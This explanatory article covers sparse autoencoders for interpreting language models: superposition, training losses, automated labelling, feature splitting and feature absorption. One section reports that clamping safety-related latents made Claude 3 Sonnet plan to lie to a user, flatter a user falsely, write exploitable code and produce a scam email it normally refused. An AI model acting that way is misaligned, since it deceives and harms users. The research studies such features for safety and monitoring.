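# Sparse autoencoder features: from claims of monosemanticity to measured usefulness

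## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it was expected to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the numbers the model computes partway through a text and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from unlabeled examples. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what trained networks do by analyzing the parts of their internal computation. Early work on small language models includes *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI developer Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to two commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet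 and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Many researchers hoped that each dictionary entry would stand for one concept a person could name, so that people could read a model's internal state.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a shared vector and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, one layer's output stays there until a later layer's output cancels it.

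The single neuron is the natural place to start when interpreting a neural network. A neuron is one number in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each of its numbers separately. Researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron, as Anthropic pointed out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, but most neurons have no single meaning. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image classifier has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one concept would be monosemantic.

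Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out a possible cause. Suppose that a model represents each feature, meaning some property of the input such as "this is French", as a direction in activation space. The activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because when one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly present too. If most features are absent most of the time, the benefit of storing more features can outweigh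 the interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. Its output passed through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When all five features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

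The evidence from trained language models is less direct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2023 experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which a sum of three neurons almost perfectly separated one compound word from other combinations of its tokens, while individual neurons of this kind also fired on unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce that pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model held more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either, because they can occur without it. If two features are stored at right angles in a layer of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap.

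Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each represent a single feature, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even in networks where only one neuron fires at a time. They explained this with an example in which four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. They therefore left the model as it was and looked for a way to decompose its activations after training.

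### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for an activation with n numbers in it. An SAE has m latents, where m is usually many times larger than n, and it works in two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, whose matrix E has one row per latent. To compute a latent's value, the encoder takes the dot product of that latent's row with x (multiply the matching numbers and add them up), adds a bias from b, and replaces a negative result with zero. The second line is the decoder, whose matrix D has one column per latent. That column is the latent's direction, its entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, then adds up the results and a constant c to get the reconstruction x̂.

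Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. S(z) grows with the number or strength of active latents, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Without such a penalty the problem has no unique solution, because there are infinitely many ways to write the same x when there are more directions than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

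This loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful or how the language model uses the activation next. Any match between latents and concepts is a by-product of compact reconstruction. This can be easy to miss because many papers call the SAE's units "features", the same word they use for whatever the model itself represents. Shi and colleagues call the SAE's units *latents* because the method has yet to establish whether they correspond to the model's features.

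SAE designs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design combines the ReLU with an L1 penalty, which sets S(z) to the sum of all latent values and so pushes them all towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the N × k largest values across a batch of N activations, so some tokens can use more latents than others. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own learned threshold, zero anything below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

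The three later designs all aim to fix the same problem, which is that an L1 penalty discourages large latent values as well as numerous ones. Suppose one latent, with a direction of length 1, has to reproduce an input of strength 2, and λ is 0.4. The value that minimises (2 − z)² + 0.4z is 1.8, so the SAE underestimates the feature even when it has found exactly the right direction. Training can also lower the L1 penalty without changing the SAE's output, by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the decoder columns to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every column at length 1.

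TopK removes the shrinkage but uses the same number of latents for every token, even when there is little to describe. BatchTopK lets this number vary. In one BatchTopK dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues found activations that used a single latent and others that used more than 80. After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold, so that a latent's value for one text does not depend on which other texts are in its batch. Later variants make other changes. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

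Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. An explained variance of 0 means that the SAE reconstructs activations no better than always predicting the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. For a given design and dictionary size, lowering L0 tends to lower explained variance. An SAE scores well if it reaches high explained variance at low L0, but its dictionary may still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary, which could give every possible activation its own entry and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent, yet reveal no structure.

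### A worked example with three directions

A two-dimensional example can show the whole mechanism. It has three features, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues saw their toy networks learn this arrangement. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. The three directions are both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, and all biases are zero.

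| Input | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁, exact |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | half the input |
| 2d₁ + d₂ | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5d₁, with d₂ lost |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | zero |

With one feature present, the interference on the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact at any strength. With two equally strong features present, each lowers the other's reading, and the SAE returns each at half its strength. If one is twice as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears. In the last row, the three directions cancel, so the input is the zero vector. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features present.

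So the method depends on features rarely being active together. If each of the three features is active independently 1 per cent of the time, about 1 in 100 of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. At 30 per cent, it is about one in three. Real activation spaces have far more dimensions, so two directions can overlap much less than they do here, but many more features may be active at once, and the small overlaps add up.

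A solver that tried each pair of directions in turn would do better on the second and third rows, because any input made from two of these directions has only one such description. Bricken and colleagues considered similar iterative methods but mostly set them aside, partly because of scale. They also worried that a strong solver might find features that the language model itself cannot access, since the model computes with simple layers much like an SAE's encoder. They accepted a weaker method in the hope that its errors would resemble the model's own limits.

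### Linear probes, AUC and out-of-distribution tests

The main alternative to SAEs is an older method, the linear probe, which is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one property from raw activations. To detect French, for example, they collect activations from French and non-French text, then fit a weight vector w and a constant a so that the score w·x + a is high when the activation x comes from French text and low otherwise. A probe takes little compute to train, but it can detect only a property that someone has chosen to label.

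A linear probe can read many properties even from a network with random weights, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. A failed probe also does not show that the property is absent. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-or-off features stored in opposite directions along one line. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either. So an SAE could in principle pick up something that a linear probe misses.

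Comparisons between the two often report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing is harder because the test data differ in kind from the training data. For example, a probe for false statements might be trained on geography and tested on medicine. If it had actually learned which place names tend to appear in false statements, its AUC would be high on geography but drop sharply on medicine.

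### Two hopes

People expected two things from SAEs. The first was that latents would be the model's own concepts, the parts it actually computes with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this as a basic premise of the method, that training for accurate and sparse reconstruction yields directions that line up with the true ones. Bricken and colleagues were more guarded. They left open whether models are made of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign of something real. Readable latents are not enough to support this expectation; the evidence should also show that the directions are the right ones and that changing them alters the model's behaviour in ways the interpretation predicted.

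The other, practical hope was that the latents would let people do things they could not do before. Bricken and colleagues listed several, including monitoring a network for a particular feature, changing its behaviour predictably, and designing inputs that activate a chosen feature. Researchers also hoped to trace a computation step by step using transcoders, related sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes. Testing these hopes means comparing what people can do with these tools to what they can already do with a probe, a prompt or ordinary reading.

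A sparse autoencoder can be useful for some tasks even if its latents don't match the model's own concepts. For example, a latent might fire on both sarcasm and complaints, which the model itself keeps separate. An analyst who skims the latent's strongest examples in a million customer messages may still find a kind of sarcastic complaint that nobody had thought to search for. Other uses require a closer match. An auditor can conclude from an inactive "deception" latent that a model isn't deceiving anyone only if the latent covers the model's whole concept of deception. If the dictionary missed part of that concept, the latent could stay inactive even while the model was deceiving someone.

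## What people found by reading the features

The first evidence about latents came from reading them, which means running a large body of text through a language model, recording where one latent is active, and looking for what those places have in common. Early studies also compared latents with the model's own neurons, and changed a latent's value to see whether the output changed accordingly.

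### The Arabic script latent

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. They looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

One of the other latents fires on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. The script makes a good test case because a program can recognise it from its character codes, so nobody has to judge whether it is present. Arabic script accounts for 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent near the top of its range.

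These figures measure specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the latent fires. The Arabic latent does less well on sensitivity, which is how often it fires when the concept is present. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the first latent's value and a computed score for Arabic script was 0.74. The correlations for similar latents were 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues attributed the low base64 figure mostly to a score that also picked up other kinds of string.

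When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero throughout a passage, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The single neuron that tracked the latent best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part of it, so studying neurons alone would not have revealed the latent. In a second model, trained from a different random starting point, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's.

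Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to check. To judge the typical latent, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only the examples that activate them most strongly. The scale ran to 14 and covered how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well the examples and the effects on output fitted it. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented, while the median latent scored 12. The gap is large, but it rests on one author's ratings of only 162 latents and neurons.

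### Larger models

Huben and colleagues obtained similar results at about the same time on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers. They had a language model label the latents and score the labels, and did the same for directions from other methods, including the model's raw dimensions, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA). Latents scored far higher than all of these in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Huben and colleagues suggested that latents in later layers might be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

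Neither study showed that the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million that did.

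Many of these latents were more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent was the most active in every case. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained no images. It fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

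Another latent responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on calls that pass a function the wrong kind of input. Templeton and colleagues suspected that many other latents represent other kinds of error.

### The Golden Gate demonstration and the safety-related latents

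Templeton and colleagues then tested whether these latents influence what the model writes by clamping them, which means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. With the Golden Gate latent clamped to ten times the highest value they had observed, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code error latent at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped the same latent to a large negative value, the model gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

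They also found latents for topics that matter to AI safety, among them deception, bias, flattery, biological weapons and hidden "backdoors" in software. Clamping often produced the matching behaviour:

| Latent | Clamped to | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times its maximum | Wrote a program with a memory error that attackers can exploit |
| Flattering praise | 5 times | Praised a user lavishly for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
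| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email, where it normally refused |
| Internal conflict | 2 times | Admitted that it could not forget a word the user had asked it to forget |

These examples show that clamping a feature can push the model's output towards the concept in the feature's label. They are weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, because most of the clamped values are far outside their natural range. Templeton and colleagues said that forcing the model to produce hateful text in this way did not mean it would do so in normal use. They also had not rigorously compared clamping with other steering methods.

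Templeton and colleagues were also careful about what the safety-related latents implied. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will have some representation of betrayal, and a model can represent lying without telling lies. When they asked Sonnet about itself, the latents that fired included ones for ghosts, for robots and for AI that escapes human control. A model might use a latent for dangerous AI simply to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless, so this result is not necessarily alarming. They wrote that their work did not show that any of the latents were "*actually* useful for safety".

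### Labelling latents automatically

No team can read 12 million latents by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Most current methods build on the one in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and asked for a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used that description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of another passage. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

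Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used simpler tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first recorded where each latent fired in 10 million tokens of text. They then gave an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked, and it generated a label. One latent fired on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

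A second pass scores the label by treating it as a classifier. In a test called detection, the scoring model uses the label to predict which of several excerpts activate the latent. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model uses the label to predict which excerpts have the right tokens marked. Disagreement between the tests can be useful, because a label that names the right word but omits the context the word must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

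Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels for a million latents would cost $200. Checking the labels can cost much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 latents for about $50, and $45 of that went on scoring the labels. Newer systems let the labelling model revise its work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that tests and refines its label over several rounds.

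### Why a good label can mislead

A label depends on the excerpts used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and accurate for those examples but often failed to describe the rest. When they sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, some labels became too broad to mean much. Many scoring methods are also biased toward strong activations, because they test labels on a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that, for a latent that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether the label distinguishes large activations from zero.

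It is often unclear what weak activations mean. Templeton and colleagues suggested that a low value may represent low confidence or an idea merely related to the main one, that the label may be slightly wrong, or that overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The dictionary may also be inaccurate, and Bricken and colleagues noted that a latent whose direction is slightly off would look worst at low values. Both groups argued that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effects on the output. This is a good reason to label the strong activations first, but the label may still be inaccurate for the weak ones.

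A high score also doesn't guarantee that a latent stands for a single concept. Huben and colleagues listed the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, with scores from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring latent's label described activity on "the number '5'" and weaker activity on personal names and some nouns. The label predicted the latent's activity fairly well because it mentioned two unrelated things.

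Low sensitivity is harder to notice. Huben and colleagues found a latent that fires only on apostrophes but skips many of them, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", which have their own latents. Someone who reads the latent's examples sees only apostrophes and labels it an apostrophe latent. They can't see the apostrophes it skipped, because the examples include only places where it fired.

Standard scoring can also miss cases where the concept is present but the latent does not fire. Suppose a concept appears in 0.2 per cent of excerpts and a latent fires on only half of those. A detection test uses 50 excerpts on which the latent fired and 50 random ones on which it did not. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the excerpts where it did not fire contains the concept, so about 19 tests in 20 will include no misses, and the label can get a perfect score even though the latent misses half of the excerpts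 that contain the concept. A better test would measure sensitivity by collecting text that fits the label and counting how often the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble doing this rigorously at scale, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way and because the latent may represent something narrower than its label. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed poor sensitivity among their reasons for doubting that SAEs would transform the field.

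Smith and colleagues also objected to the usual way of grading a whole dictionary, which is to average the scores of randomly chosen latents. This counts a latent that fires once in a million tokens as much as one that fires on every fifth token. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, for example, 990 might each detect one particular pair of words, such as "prime minister", with each firing on 1 token in 100,000 and scoring a perfect 1. The other ten might fire on a fifth of all tokens, make no sense to anyone, and score 0. The average would be 0.99, even though almost every latent that fired on ordinary text would be one of the ten.

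Smith and colleagues explored weighting each score by how often the latent fires:

weighted score = (sum of frequency × score) / (sum of frequencies)

For the imaginary dictionary, this gives 0.0099 / 2.0099, or about 0.005. The weighted score is closer to what people see when they type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Smith and colleagues observed that the latents that fire there often don't match a crisp explanation. Frequencies depend on the text, so the weighted score changes with the dataset. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of one dataset, while 15 per cent did so in a dataset closer to the one used for training.

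### Reading latents from the weights

A label describing the text that activates a latent may contain little information about how the latent affects the output. Bricken and colleagues checked this by giving a language model a latent's label and asking whether the latent would make particular tokens more likely. The model was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

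Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents directly from the weights instead of from examples. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by this matrix shows which tokens the latent makes more likely. A similar calculation with the encoder and the matrix at the model's input shows which tokens tend to activate it. For one latent in the model Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

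Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models qualified. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share based on output tokens rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over half in the last. They then removed qualifying latents one at a time while the model ran. The median change in the score of a latent's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic latent of matched size at the same position changed that score by 0.02 to 0.13.

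The figure of one quarter depends on Liu and Deng's three cutoffs. They set each at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's latents pass each criterion automatically. The removal test also used the text on which each latent fired most strongly. A latent can fail the standard without being meaningless. For example, a latent for sarcasm need not favour a group of similar words. Liu and Deng suggest that some latents instead influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, which a label based on the surrounding text wouldn't reveal.

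### What the model uses and what the dictionary lacks

The founding studies are good evidence that many latents track concepts people recognise, but showing that the model relies on those latents for a particular answer takes a further experiment. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany changed. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are sensible steps towards the answer.

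Someone who read only the most active latents would have missed most of this. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the same method mostly found latents that represented the input or the output, not interesting steps in between.

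Reading features also cannot show that a dictionary is complete. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements did not. They roughly estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction can still carry information about a concept without its own latent by combining other latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expected that finding the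 rest with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

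## Feature splitting, feature absorption and whether there is one right set of features

A larger dictionary contains concepts that a smaller one missed, but it also divides up concepts that the smaller one had already found. Researchers call this division feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 text in one dictionary and three in a larger one. The three latents fired on letters, on digits and on stretches of base64 that encode ordinary text.

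At first, splitting seemed to be a harmless refinement. Each of the three latents has a clear meaning, and latents with related meanings tend to have similar decoder directions, so a reader can find the whole group. Bricken and colleagues had also conjectured that a large enough dictionary might arrive at the model's "true features", as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If so, a small dictionary would be a coarse version of the right one.

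Some later examples fit this picture. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with two latents for tokens that start with the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. They detected the split with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k latents. Going from one latent to two raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. (The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Little is lost in this kind of split, because someone who wants to detect all tokens that start with L can use both latents.

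### Latents with unexpected gaps

Chanin and colleagues found that when narrower latents appear, the general latent can remain but fail to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. They used a spelling task because anyone can check the first letter of a token, which makes every miss easy to identify. The reading above leaves out this case, because it assumes that narrower latents either replace the general latent completely or leave it unchanged.

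"A is for Absorption" tested how well SAE latents identify the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt gave two words with their first letters, then a third word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the third word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then ran the same activations through SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One or two latents usually stood out, but no SAE did as well as the probes. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. Those from SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms.

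In one dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085 fired instead. Its examples were all variants of "short", and nothing about them suggested spelling.

Chanin and colleagues then checked which latent the model's answer depended on. They set each latent to zero and measured how far the score for S fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the "short" latent was supplying the information that the word starts with S.

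The overlap between latent 1085's direction and the S probe's is easy to miss. Their cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for directions that coincide, was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to the probe. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

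Chanin and colleagues use the term feature absorption for cases where a general latent does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent represents its direction there instead. The Arabic latent that did not activate on the prefix "al-" and the apostrophe latent that did not activate on "don't" may be examples, though the researchers who found them had no test for absorption.

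To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first used k-sparse probes to find all the latents that each letter's feature had split into, such as the two for L. They then collected the tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. For each token, they found the latent whose removal most lowered the correct letter's score. They counted the token as a case of absorption if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025 and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

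The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and dictionaries with a lower L0, but showed no obvious pattern by layer. Every SAE the researchers tested showed some absorption, including those they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. So training a wider dictionary to recover missing concepts tends to make the latents for general concepts less reliable.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the general latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues chose the cutoffs by inspecting examples, though they report that a range of values would give similar results.

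### Why training rewards absorption

A short calculation shows how this follows from the loss. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Most S tokens have activation p, but a share q are the word "short" and have activation p + c, so c never appears without p.

An SAE with a separate latent for each direction would use p and c as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns. On "short", both latents fire with a value of 1. The SAE can get the same reconstruction with fewer active latents by making these changes:

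- The encoder row of the S latent becomes p − c. Its dot product with p is still 1, but its dot product with p + c is 1 − 1 = 0, so it is silent on "short".
- The encoder row of the "short" latent becomes √2 c, and its decoder column becomes (p + c)/√2, which still has length 1. On "short" it takes the value √2, and √2 × (p + c)/√2 is exactly p + c.

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
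| Values of the S and "short" latents on other S words | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Values of the S and "short" latents on "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 1 + q | 1 |
| Average L1 | 1 + q | 1 + 0.414q |

With q = 0.25, absorption lowers the average L0 from 1.25 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 1.25 to about 1.10, with no reconstruction error. The S latent now misses a quarter of the S tokens, and no term in the loss penalizes this. A single word would never make up a quarter of the S tokens, but absorption lowers the loss for any q above zero, and many words can each account for a small share of the tokens the S latent misses.

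Training can also reach absorption in small steps. Suppose the S latent's encoder row is p − δc and the "short" latent's decoder column points along c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If the reconstruction stays exact, the L1 penalty on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This falls as δ grows, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every step lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for decoder columns of any length, where the penalty falls to 1.

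Absorption lowers the penalty more when the specific feature is stronger. If c is five times as strong as p, the penalty on each "short" token falls by 0.90, compared with 0.59 when they are equally strong. With the stronger c, the absorbing latent's cosine similarity with p is only about 0.2, which helps explain why the overlap was so small in the real dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained small SAEs on four artificial features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present on 5 per cent of inputs, occur only with another, present on 25 per cent. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, which was in a fifth of the common feature's occurrences.

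Absorption was partial when the rarer feature could occur alone 5 per cent of the time. The common feature's latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both features. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents. Absorption frees one of these latents to reduce error elsewhere.

The activation still contains the information after absorption. Its dot product with p is 1 on every S token, including "short", so a linear probe along p still classifies all of them correctly. The SAE's reconstruction contains the information too. An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

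### Whether a dictionary can be complete and its entries basic

Absorption is a fault in particular latents, whereas Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs could find one right dictionary at all. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 768 to 98,304 latents.

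To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, they inserted single latents from a larger one into it, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the stitched SAE counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too much computation, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma) tended to be new.

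By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. So small dictionaries leave some things out entirely and describe others coarsely.

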